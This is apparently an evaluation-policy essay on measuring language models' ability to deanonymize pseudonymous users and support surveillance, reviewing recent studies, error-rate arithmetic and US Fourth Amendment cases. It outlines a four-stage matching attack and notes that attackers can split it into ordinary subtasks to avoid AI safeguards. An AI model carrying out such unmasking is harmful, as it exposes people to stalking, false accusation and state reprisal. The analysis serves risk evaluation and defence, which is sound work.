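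1. **Extract.** A language model turns each user's comments, posts and biography into a short profile of the facts they reveal.

2. **Search.** Software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the 100 Hacker News profiles closest to the LinkedIn profile.

3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 candidates or abstains. If it picks one, a stronger model compares that candidate with the LinkedIn profile in more detail.

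4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker reports only the matches above a chosen score.

At 99% precision, the full attack found 45.1% of the 987 people in the test. Without the reasoning stage it found 4.4%, so embeddings are good at producing a shortlist but poor at choosing from it. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The paper's analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for what seems to be the same setting as the 45.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is hundreds of times higher than the adapted Netflix method's.

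The older method's 0.1% is partly due to a poor fit with the data, because Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each user to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The older method still works well on film ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), it picked the right person out of 1,000 about 98% of the time when given eight slightly altered ratings per person, and GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. With only two ratings, the older method fell to 56–60% and GPT-5 to 79%. Language models therefore help most when there are few clues or the clues have to be found in prose.

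The agent that searched the open web for the 338 Hacker News users had no fixed candidate pool. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. This is a single result under one set of conditions, which is not enough to plot a curve.

### Known answers and consent

To score any of these attacks, researchers need to know the correct answers. But people who post under a pseudonym have usually not agreed to let anyone test whether they can be identified. Lermen and colleagues found two ways around this problem.

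The Hacker News tests left out the LinkedIn links that users had put in their biographies and any detail, such as the name of a code repository, that would lead straight to the person in a web search. They kept the names of colleagues and local cafés, because a search for those finds the colleague or the café, not the user.

The Reddit tests split one user's history into two artificial accounts. One dataset separates a user's posts in the largest film forum from their posts in five smaller ones. Another separates comments written before and after a gap of a year. This produces thousands of pairs that are known to match, without revealing anyone's real name. However, both halves were written under the same username, and someone with a secret second account may use it to write about quite different things.

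The Hacker News tests have a more serious bias, because people who link their own accounts probably leave more clues than people who are hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for ordinary profiles, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often. Even if they are right, precision would fall with recall. If the agent had found only half as many users and still made 25 mistakes, its precision would have been 82%:

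113 / (113 + 25) ≈ 82%

Tests on Anthropic's partly redacted interviews suggest how large the bias can be. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. These scientists had described particular projects, which makes them unusually easy to trace. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

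Because nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, Wen and Li then built a test with known answers. They had a language model invent 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to their own public pages. The five best configurations named the right person in 47 to 48% of these interviews, about 14 times the share in the real ones. Part of the gap is because Wen and Li could count a match in the real interviews only if they could confirm it, but much of it is probably because the people on r/IAmA had chosen to be public. Such a test can show which of two models is better at deanonymization, but not what share of the population is at risk.

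Other researchers avoid using unwilling targets. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, invented every person in their test, arguing that informed consent is nearly impossible to get for a study of how far privacy can be violated. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took most of their photographs themselves and posed for the selfies.

Ethics also limits what researchers can publish. Lermen and colleagues did not attack any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts, and they withheld their matching code and datasets. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the tests, as with private hacking suites. But the reason for secrecy is stronger here, because a leaked set of matched accounts could harm the people in it, not just spoil a test as a leaked CTF solution would.

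### A curve that never reaches the cutoff

The most obvious way to grade these tasks is by the size of the candidate pool, because candidates are easy to count. Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes and extrapolated the trend to pools they couldn't test.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
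| 30,000 | 59.0% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% |

Recall falls steadily as the pool grows, as the cutoff method requires, but it is still above 50% at 89,000 candidates, the largest pool measured. A cutoff of 10%, or even 50%, therefore shows only that the difficulty level is somewhere above 89,000 candidates.

The line that Lermen and colleagues fitted to the measured points, with N as the number of candidates, is:

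recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

On this line, recall falls to 10% at about 8.9 billion candidates, which is more than the number of people alive. It falls to 50% at about 280,000. The second figure is more plausible, but it still depends on the line staying straight beyond the data.

A cutoff of 60% falls within the range of the data, at roughly 23,000 candidates. But the line slopes so gently that the level depends mostly on the choice of cutoff. Moving the cutoff by 10 percentage points changes the level by a factor of 13, while the statistical uncertainty in the measured recall, about 3 points either way, changes it by a factor of two.

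In hacking, a low cutoff is justified because an attacker may be able to try again until an attempt works. That justification also fails for deanonymization, where rerunning an attack on the people it missed may produce more names but the attacker can't tell whether any of them is right. A recall of 10% may be of little use to someone who wants to unmask one particular critic, but it would let an agency with a million matchable targets identify 100,000 of them. Whoever sets the cutoff would therefore have to decide how many exposed people are too many, which is a judgement about harm, not difficulty.

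### What pool size leaves out

Lermen and colleagues ran three tests with pools of about 10,000 candidates. At 90% precision, recall was 63.2% for matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, 67.3% for matching earlier and later Reddit comments, and 8.5% for matching film discussions. Pool size is not a good measure of difficulty, since recall varied this widely across pools of similar size.

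The film test was much harder because the attack could use only film reviews, and nearly half of the users had just one film that they mentioned in both halves of their history. The attack's success depended heavily on the number of films the two halves had in common.

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
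| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

People who write more usually leave more of this overlap, so the difficulty depends partly on how much a person has written. Grading by films in common produces a curve that crosses 10% at around four or five films, but that number applies only to this kind of evidence and a pool of this size. In the test by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 found 79% of people from only two ratings, because the pool was a tenth as large and each rating came with a score and an approximate date.

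Pool size also affects some tests more than others. With 10,000 candidates, the Reddit comments were slightly easier to match than the LinkedIn profiles. With a million, Lermen and colleagues project recall of about 35% for the Reddit comments and 45% for the LinkedIn profiles, which would reverse the order. Both projections are rough, but they show that an evaluator can't assume the harder of two tests will stay harder in a larger pool.

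The type of clue also matters, and its effect depends on what the model is asked to do. Ko and colleagues made 60 pairs of small tables, each with exactly one person who appeared in both. Some pairs could be linked by personal traits, some by times and places, and some by a mixture. When they asked GPT-5 to find anyone who appeared in both tables, it succeeded in 90% of the time-and-place cases and 80% of the personal-trait cases. When they named the person to look for, it succeeded in 65% of the time-and-place cases and 95% of the personal-trait cases. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, so the first difference may be chance, though the second is less likely to be. Ko and colleagues recommend reporting each type of clue separately, because a model that looks safe on average may be very good at linking people by one type.

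Some targets have no account in the pool, and the right response is then to abstain. An attacker searching for a pseudonymous account often doesn't know whether one exists. Abstaining is never the right response in a hacking suite where every task has a known solution.

To put all these tasks on one scale, an evaluator would have to decide how many extra candidates add as much difficulty as one missing film or an unfamiliar type of clue. The results so far suggest that this number varies with the data, the request and the model.

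### Personal attributes, photographs and writing style

Researchers have also tested models on privacy attacks other than deanonymization, including inferring personal attributes from social media posts, locating photographs and recognising an author's writing style. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results on location. It lets models look around in street-level images and compares the best models with finalists at the world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where such images come from. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell which news articles a particular journalist wrote.

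| Study | Task | Metric | Leading model result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Infer 12 attributes of invented people from posts and pictures | Average score out of 100 | 54 | 37, from 20 graduate students |
| Mao and colleagues | Locate street scenes from championship rounds | Points out of 5,000 | 4,352 | 4,770, from the better finalist in each round |
| Luo and colleagues | Locate everyday photographs, with three guesses | Share within 564 metres | 22% | Models with one or three guesses averaged about twice the non-experts' rate |
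| Zhang and Zhang | Recognise articles by one suspected author | F1, from 0 to 1 | 0.645 | None |

Scores varied widely by attribute. In the comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues, Gemini scored 92 on occupation to the students' 55, but the students scored 35 on education to Gemini's 16.5. Both scored zero on income. Income may be hard to infer, or the invented posts may have contained no clue to it. There is no way to tell from the test, because nobody showed that each attribute could be worked out from the posts. The human baseline is also unusual, since the students were allowed to use search engines and language models. They took 486 minutes in total, compared with Gemini's 196.

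The championship comparison is not quite fair either. The players had one minute per round and an interactive map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. The human score also uses the better of two finalists in each round, so it is higher than a single expert's would be. In another test of the same skill, *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers' average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 kilometres depending on how much they had played, so whether models beat non-experts depends a lot on which non-experts took part.

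For privacy, the metric matters more than the ranking. The best model's score in Mao and colleagues' test corresponds to an error of about 207 kilometres, and the finalists' scores to about 70 kilometres. Those errors are impressively small for a game, but too large to lead a stalker to someone's home. Luo and colleagues count a guess as correct only if it falls within 564 metres, the radius in California's legal definition of precise geolocation. They used ordinary photographs, such as selfies and pictures of houses. They tested models from 2025, so current models may well do better.

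Luo and colleagues also come closest to providing a graded set of tasks. Their first level covers photographs of an identifiable person in a public place, the second covers a home with no identifiable person, and the third covers both together. Models became less accurate with each level, although the levels rank photographs by sensitivity rather than difficulty. Photographs with clues only in reflections were the hardest, with 3.5% of first guesses within the radius, and the researchers had to put them in a separate class.

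The writing-style results show that the agent's usefulness to an attacker depends heavily on the attacker's data. Zhang and Zhang's F1 score of 0.645, which combines precision and recall, is too low to justify accusing anyone of having written an article. Without a suspect, the agent did far worse. It searched the web for possible authors, and its list of 20 names included the right one for only 1.2% of articles. When Zhang and Zhang gave it a database of other articles by known journalists, that share rose to 78.1%. A newspaper group or a state agency could build such a database, but a lone harasser probably could not. A threat model for privacy attacks therefore has to state which data the attacker holds.

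### Test practices that carry over

Privacy attack tests need repeated runs as much as hacking tests do. Ko and colleagues drew three samples of 1,000 Netflix users. With two ratings per person, Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time on average, plus or minus 19 points. A single sample could have made the model look much better or much worse than the older method.

Human baselines would also be useful, but deanonymization still lacks a good one. Lermen and colleagues say their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they did not time any investigators. If someone timed skilled investigators on people whose identities are known, evaluators could grade targets by working time, as the AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks. These grades would reflect pool size, clues and writing together, but would still depend on the data the investigators could use.

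Strong elicitation matters because models often decline to answer. On 80 locations that Mao and colleagues chose themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged only 1,243 points, mainly because it so often said it didn't know. On the locations where it did answer, it averaged 4,324. More reasoning also helps. Wen and Li found that GPT-5.6 Terra identified 38.9% of the interviewees with no reasoning and 48.1% with the most.

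Evaluators also need to examine what a model finds, not just what it reports. When Wen and Li told models to protect the interviewees' privacy, two configurations named nobody, but one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still retrieved pages naming the right person in 62% of cases. An evaluator who scored only the final answers would have concluded that the model couldn't identify the interviewees.

Contamination checks carry over to privacy attacks, but their results mean something different. Mao and colleagues worried that models had seen the broadcast championship rounds in training, so they compared the results with those on their own 80 locations. The two sets ranked the models almost identically, and 19 of the 23 models did better on the new locations, which suggests that memory wasn't inflating the championship scores. Wen and Li turned off web search and found that three open-weight models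 could still name 15 to 28% of the interviewees. A remembered solution makes a hacking test less valid, whereas a model that remembers someone's identity exposes that person in practice. Such recall is still weak evidence of how well the model would identify people who don't appear in its training data. Evaluators should therefore report results with and without search.

### Confidence scores in place of a flag

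A model attacking a computer can run its exploit and see whether it works. In deanonymization, the closest substitute is the model's own confidence, which Wen and Li found to be surprisingly reliable for some models. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18 to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of the names marked as high or very high confidence.

An attacker can't rely on such confidence labels without testing them first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right 97% of the time when labeled "very high" confidence, but only 44% of the time when labeled "high". An attacker would have to measure each label's accuracy on people whose identities were already known, and those people may be easier to identify than the real targets.

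Researchers who work with real anonymous data have the same difficulty. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from logs that AOL released in 2006, and could confirm 10 of the identities it proposed. They report a count rather than a success rate because they don't know how many of the 40 people were identifiable.

Without a flag or a fixed scale, evaluators can still rank targets by how many models identify them. Wen and Li did this to choose a balanced sample of 143 interviews, from those solved by only one configuration to those solved by all twelve. But the ranking depends on which models they tested, and it can't order the 316 of the 822 interviews that no configuration solved. Some of those may be very hard, and others may not contain enough information to identify anyone.

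Wen and Li want developers to test for deanonymization before they release a model. Such a test could already show whether a new model is better at it than an older one. On the sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting identified 95%. Both models were given the same interviews and the same search tool, so the comparison is informative. A developer could set a limit on this score, but it would apply only to that set of people and the data that attacker had.

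## Why surveillance has no equivalent of a decisive exploit

Hacking tests and identification tests both produce success rates, but a low rate is far more useful to an intruder than to an agency that watches a population. An intruder who gets in on the 50th attempt has reached the goal, while an agency that identifies one person in 50 has learned about only that person.

### Retries and coverage

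Suppose each attempt to break into a network succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, seven attempts give the intruder a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and 50 attempts give 99.5%. At 1% per attempt, 300 attempts give 95%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AI Security Institute's hardest network cost $168, so 50 runs at that price would cost $8,400. Real attempts are never fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. But the intruder can change the method, and a gang that wants a ransom from any company can also change the target.

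Suppose an agency wants to know who runs each of 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, and a model has a 10% chance of identifying each owner. The agency will identify about 1,000 people, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. Its coverage, the share of its targets it has identified, will be about 10%. If a better model doubled the chance of success per attempt to 20%, the agency would identify about twice as many people, but the intruder with 50 attempts would gain little, because the chance of at least one success would rise only from 99.5% to 99.999%.

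Running the model again on the other 9,000 accounts helps less than the intruder's formula suggests. Some accounts don't contain enough information to identify anyone. If s is the share of accounts that do, and q is the chance that one pass identifies the owner of such an account, then after n passes:

coverage = s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With s = 20% and q = 50%, the first pass identifies the owners of 10% of the accounts, the second brings the total to 15% and the third to 17.5%. The total never exceeds 20%, so 8,000 owners stay anonymous however often the agency tries.

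Lermen and colleagues' experiments had such ceilings. For the film test, they kept only users who had mentioned at least one film in both halves of their history, because no attack based on film tastes alone could match the others. In the test on earlier and later Reddit comments, their software shortlisted 15 candidates for each person. The right candidate was on the list about 80% of the time, so the model choosing from it could not find more than about 80% of the people.

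More reasoning had mixed effects. When the attack matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, recall was about the same with low reasoning effort (55.0%) and high effort (54.2%). At 99% precision, high effort raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped the attack more in telling good matches from doubtful ones than in finding new ones. In the film test, high effort raised recall at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%, but the attack still missed more than nine in ten people.

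An agency can raise the limit on its coverage by getting more data. It can buy another database or wait for people to post more. Lermen and colleagues warn that each new detail makes a link more likely. Coverage then grows over months or years, with no particular day on which the surveillance succeeds.

### Knowing that an attack worked

The formula for repeated attempts is only useful to an attacker who can recognise a success. Intruders usually can, because a working exploit gives them a command line on someone else's machine or opens a file that was closed to them. A failed exploit often produces an error message, which a model can use to repair the exploit before trying again.

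A wrong identification looks like a right one. In the invented case of the engineer who moved from Lisbon to Toronto, a model might name the right person or another Portuguese engineer in Toronto with similar hobbies. Either name would come with a career history and a sensible explanation of the match. If the agency runs the model again and gets the other name, it cannot choose between them from the answers alone.

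Fifty runs would make this worse. If each run had an independent 10% chance of naming the right person, the right name would almost certainly turn up at least once, but about 45 of the answers would be wrong. One success in 50 attempts gets an intruder into the network, but it leaves the agency with only a list of suspects. The agency could pick the most frequent name, which works if the wrong answers are scattered. But every run uses the same posts, so the runs will probably tend to make the same mistake.

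The agency can look for confirmation elsewhere, such as by ordering the forum to hand over the account's email address or by searching the suspect's phone. A harasser without such powers might send the person a message and see how they react, at the risk of alerting them. If each check took ten minutes, checking 100,000 names would take one person almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Well-tested confidence scores can reduce the number of checks.

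Surveillance can also harm people when it fails. A failed cyber attack usually leaves the target unharmed, so a model that is worse at hacking is generally safer. But a mistaken identification may send the police to the wrong person's home. A less accurate model could therefore do more harm than a more accurate one if its users trusted both equally.

### False matches among a million accounts

The number of wrong identifications depends heavily on how many of the accounts searched have no true match. Suppose an agency has a list of known dissidents and wants to know which of a million forum accounts belong to them, and only 10,000 do. The attack finds half of those 10,000 (a recall of 50%) and wrongly links 1% of the other 990,000 to someone on the list.

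right matches = 50% × 10,000 = 5,000

wrong matches = 1% × 990,000 = 9,900

precision = 5,000 / (5,000 + 9,900) ≈ 34%

About two thirds of the reported matches are wrong, although the attack wrongly matches only one in 100 unrelated accounts. If half of the million accounts belonged to people on the list, the same attack would report 250,000 correct matches and 5,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 98%. The problem would not show up in a test where every account has a true match.

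Lermen and colleagues give a general formula. Let π be the share of targets that have a true match, R the recall, F the share of matchable targets that the attack links to the wrong person, and E the share of unmatchable targets that it links to anyone:

precision = πR / (πR + πF + (1 − π)E)

The example has π = 1%, R = 50%, F = 0 and E = 1%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the attack could make only about 556 wrong matches, so E would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800.

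An attacker can lower E by reporting only the most certain matches, but will then find fewer of the true ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision. If that is right, an attacker could search almost any crowd and trust the few names that came back, but the estimate depends on an error rate too low for their data to confirm. In a million accounts with 100 true matches, the attack would find nine people and could make only one wrong match, so E would have to be about one in a million. The researchers measured E on only 5,000 unmatchable profiles. Even an attack that made no mistakes on those profiles could have a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, which would mean 600 wrong matches beside the nine right ones. The researchers also warn that their measure varies a lot when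 matches are rare.

Whether a precision of 34% is good enough depends on what the agency does with the list. A careful investigator would treat the 14,900 names as leads and drop most of them. A government that puts everyone on the list under travel restrictions would punish 9,900 people for accounts they don't own, but it might accept those errors. The same model would then be a poor tool for the investigator but an adequate one for the government. Hacking has no close parallel, because an exploit that doesn't work is useless to any attacker.

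### Consequences for thresholds

Grading a model by the hardest tasks it can sometimes solve makes sense for hacking because attackers can reuse an exploit. Once a model has found a way through a browser's defences, the same code may work on millions of unpatched copies, so a single success on a very hard task matters a lot. Identifying an anonymous person, by contrast, reveals only that person's identity. If a model unmasks an extremely careful whistleblower, perhaps because of one slip in an old post, that is little evidence of how many ordinary forum users it could identify.

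For surveillance, the average success rate over the whole population is a better measure than the cutoff. Two of the invented hacking models from the discussion of cutoffs, A and C, are equal by the cutoff method because both had a difficulty level of 4.2 at the 10% cutoff, but A succeeded on 47% of all attempts and C on 21%. If the tasks were people to identify, with equal numbers in each grade, A would expose more than twice as many. To use the average, evaluators would have to match the mix of easy and hard cases to the real population, which isn't necessary with the cutoff method.

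The average has no natural threshold, though. A working exploit can take an intruder from having nothing to having everything on the server, but an agency that has identified 10,000 people does only slightly more harm by identifying one more. Someone can still set a limit at 10,000, just as governments set speed limits, but they have to choose the number by judging how much exposure is acceptable, because test results can't determine it.

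Surveillance may well have a tipping point too, when so many people have been exposed that the rest stop speaking freely. Lermen and colleagues list this chilling effect among the possible harms of deanonymization. But the tipping point would depend on what people believe about the agency. A few well-publicised arrests could silence a forum even if a model can barely identify its members, and a secret programme with high coverage might silence nobody. A developer testing a model before release can't measure those beliefs.

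Defenders also have fewer ways to respond to privacy attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people keep discovering and patching software flaws, and that defenders can use a model to find a flaw before attackers do. If a developer holds back a hacking model for a few months, companies can use the time to repair their software. They can't patch a post from 2015 in the same way, because copies remain even if its author deletes it, and later models can read those copies with more skill. Privacy attacks can therefore exploit things people wrote when connecting them would have taken too much work.

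Some measures help protect data that attackers don't yet hold. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. They are pessimistic about AI companies blocking the attack itself, because an attacker can split it into summarising, searching and ranking, which are ordinary uses of a language model. Such requests are much harder to recognise as part of an attack than a request to exploit a server.

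### How American courts tried to draw a line

US judges have dealt with a similar problem for more than 15 years. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to carry out a "search" for evidence of a crime. Surveillance can last for any length of time, but courts must give a yes-or-no answer on whether it is a search, much as a developer must decide whether a model is in a tier.

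In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a container and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on public roads. It added that different principles might apply if technology allowed much more sweeping surveillance.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. faced a stronger case in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court ruled that this was a search, even though each trip took place in public. It reasoned that a stranger might see one of the trips, but nobody was likely to observe all of them. It also reasoned that a month of trips reveals things no single trip does, such as what a person does regularly or never does. For example, a series of visits to a doctor may reveal an illness, while one visit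 reveals little. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, because many small pieces together make a picture. The court didn't need to decide exactly where the line fell between one trip and 28 days.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the ground that the police had physically attached the device to the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also accepted that long-term tracking invades privacy. Justice Alito wrote that the police had surely crossed the line before the four-week mark, again without saying where that line was.

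Courts had traditionally asked whether each police action was a search on its own. Under the mosaic theory, a series of actions could be a search even if none of them was one individually. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the law professor Orin Kerr urged courts to reject the theory. He thought judges would struggle to apply it. They would have to decide how long tracking could last before it became a search, whether to add GPS data to camera footage, whether a pause between two periods of tracking restarted the count, and which evidence to exclude once the police had gone too far.

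The first number came from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records of which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court ruled that getting seven days of such records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period might not be. It stressed that people carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, that the records cover everyone, not just suspects, and that police can use them to look back in time with hardly any effort. But the seven days came from the facts of the case, and the Court did not explain why a week should count when six days might not.

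The question of shorter periods came up again in the Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police had no suspect after an armed robbery at a credit union in Virginia in 2019, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone near a given place at a given time. Google first supplied location data, without names, for 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. Police then asked for two hours of location data on nine of those phones, both inside and outside that radius, and finally for three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

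An appeals court panel had ruled that these two hours of tracking weren't a search. It relied on the mosaic theory, which had protected people against a month of tracking in *Maynard*. In the passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the panel reasoned that a single trip doesn't allow the deductions about habits that worried the *Maynard* judges.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The majority said that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. It also rejected the view that the Fourth Amendment protects people only once an intrusion "goes too far", since an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. When the government can pick the most useful two hours from a record of everyone's movements, the small size of the selection mainly benefits the government.

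The majority then listed the difficulties of a time limit, which were similar to those Kerr had raised in 2012. If a request for six hours of records did not count as a search, could an officer request a whole morning's records, skip half an hour, and then request the afternoon's? Would federal and state investigators get six hours each? Kerr had concluded from these difficulties that courts should go on judging each action separately. The Court did so, but it found that even a small request for phone location records was a search. Kerr had supported the government in the case, arguing in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that obtaining the records was probably not a search of Chatrie's papers.

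The dissenting justices would have kept a limit based on the quantity of data. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, Justice Alito argued that *Carpenter* did not extend to two hours of data centred on a public place and drawn from a service that users had chosen to switch on.

After *Chatrie*, courts seem to have little need for the mosaic theory in cases about phone location records, since they no longer have to count hours. They may still need it for surveillance of things people do in public. Nobody thinks a police officer needs a warrant to read one forum post, so a court that wanted to restrict the analysis of ten million posts would have to explain why the number matters. The same question arises with cameras. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, whom Jacobs quotes in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police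 need a warrant*, thinks *Chatrie* "plants the seeds" for requiring warrants for other mass surveillance, such as networks of street cameras, but no such rule follows from it yet.

A developer who limited how many people a user could identify would face the same puzzles as the Court. A cap of 1,000 people a day would reset at midnight, and a user with two accounts could identify 2,000. The Court avoided these puzzles by asking what kind of records the police could reach, which makes its rule much easier to apply. But the rule treats a request for 19 phones like a request for 19,000, and leaves it to the judge who issues the warrant to consider the difference.

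That judge may not be much of an obstacle. The law professor Daniel Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026), cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, after a median review of three minutes. Each approval can be reasonable while the total keeps growing. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If each 2020 warrant had covered 19 phones, as the first stage of the Chatrie search did, together they would have exposed the movements of over 200,000 phones, nearly all belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. The computer scientist Jason Hong told reporters that when costs fall this far, police "might be more prone to use it all the time". Language models have similarly cut the cost of deanonymization.

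### Sources, spyware and scams

This contrast between an intruder with one target and an agency with many weakens when the agency has only one target, when surveillance begins with a break-in, or when criminals use computers to steal small amounts from thousands of people.

An agency looking for a journalist's source may need only one name. Suppose 40 officials had access to a leaked document, and a model ranks them by how similar their other writing is to the leaker's anonymous messages. The source is fourth on the list. The agency questions the top five, searches their phones and finds the messages, so it doesn't need to investigate the other 35.

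Repeated guesses worked in this case because the agency could recognise the right answer. Retrying therefore helps with deanonymization, as it does with hacking, if the pool of candidates is small and the attacker has the power to check them. Police forces and intelligence services have that power, and most stalkers have less of it. Deanonymization still differs from hacking, since the messages may contain too little to rank anyone, and the agency interrogated four innocent officials before it found the source. But identifying a source is about as decisive as any exploit, and for the source it may be far worse than a stolen database.

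Phone spyware is an even clearer exception, because it depends on exploits. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, has infected some phones without their owners tapping on anything. One successful exploit can give the operator access to a person's messages, location and microphone. The operator knows it worked because the data arrives. Software makers can patch the flaw, as Apple did in 2021 after the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found an exploit that Pegasus used against iPhones. Until a patch comes, the operator can use the same exploit on many phones, so the harm can rise very suddenly.

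Hacking tests already cover this ability, and one such result is the flaw that GPT-6.2 Astra found in a mobile operating system. A developer can take such a result seriously without a separate surveillance tier. The same is true of the theft of a large store of personal data. A thief who breaks into a company that holds records of millions of people's movements has carried out mass surveillance with one decisive exploit.

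Unlike published text, stored data can still be protected by its holder. Until July 2025, Google kept its users' Location History in one central repository. It then moved the records to users' own devices, and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Much like a patch, the move closed off a source of data for every later request, but Google couldn't take back the records police had already obtained.

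Mass fraud shows that some cybercrime is cumulative too. A scammer who sends a million messages and deceives one reader in 1,000 has 1,000 victims, and a better model would increase that number. Meta has a tier for fraud at this scale, but the Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to define uplift that accumulates over many attackers. However, scammers can tell which messages work by whether money arrives, and can improve them. An agency that has linked 15,000 accounts to names gets no such feedback.

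The table sorts these cases by the three features that make hacking suitable for a difficulty level and a tier.

| Attack | Is one success enough? | Can the attacker tell that it worked? | Can defenders remove the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a company network | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a patch |
| Spyware on a target's phone | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a patch |
| Theft of a location database | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a patch or by not keeping the data |
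| Unmasking one source | Yes | Only by investigating further | Not for text already public |
| Mass fraud | No | Yes | Partly, for example by blocking payments |
| Identifying the members of a large forum | No | Rarely | Not for text already public |
| Following a population by camera | No | Sometimes | Partly, by deleting footage |

Surveillance resembles hacking when the watcher has to break into something to get the data. It partly resembles hacking when the watcher is looking for one person and can confirm the answer. It resembles hacking least when the data is already public or in the watcher's hands and a model is used to analyse it. A model could do this analysis well and still score zero on every hacking test. Language models have changed this last kind of surveillance the most, because reading millions of posts used to require thousands of analysts.

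## Adapting the novice and autonomous tiers to surveillance

The two main hacking tiers differ in how much skill the attacker still has to supply. A novice has little skill, and a model that attacks on its own needs almost none from its user. A stalker searching for an ex-partner's anonymous account is much like the novice, so the novice tier needs few changes to cover privacy attacks. A state agency usually has trained investigators and large stores of data but too few people to read the data, so the autonomous tier needs a new definition before it can cover surveillance.

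### A trial for stalkers and harassers

Researchers could measure novice uplift in deanonymization with a trial much like RAND's, using participants with no investigative training. One group would have search engines and people-search websites, and the other would have the model as well. Each participant would receive several pseudonymous accounts and, for each one, either name the owner or abstain.

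The targets would be volunteers who had agreed to let strangers try to identify them and had told the researchers the right answers. Some accounts should belong to people who have left no other trace online, so that abstaining is sometimes correct. The trial needs many targets as well as many participants. If 50 participants worked on the same ten accounts, one careless volunteer could change the result by several points.

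Stalkers often know their target, which makes their task easier than a stranger's. An ex-partner knows the person's job, friends, holidays and favourite expressions, and may only need to find the account that fits. In half of the tasks, the researchers could give participants a page of such facts and ask them to find the person's account. The results might differ a lot between tasks with and without these facts, and only the tasks with them resemble the threat from a former partner.

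Suppose each group makes 1,000 attempts. With search tools alone, participants name 80 owners correctly and 20 wrongly. With the model, they name 300 correctly and 120 wrongly.

uplift = 30% − 8% = 22 percentage points

precision without the model = 80 / 100 = 80%

precision with the model = 300 / 420 ≈ 71%

The model would have exposed almost four times as many people and led to six times as many false accusations. Researchers should report both figures, because a harasser may act on a wrong name as readily as a correct one.

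Consent is harder to obtain than it seems, because a search for one person often turns up relatives who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which this happened. A social media user's memorial post included a grandmother's surname, and two models searched for the surname or for genealogy records to work out where the user lived. In a trial with real people, participants should work on supervised computers, and the researchers should delete the information found.

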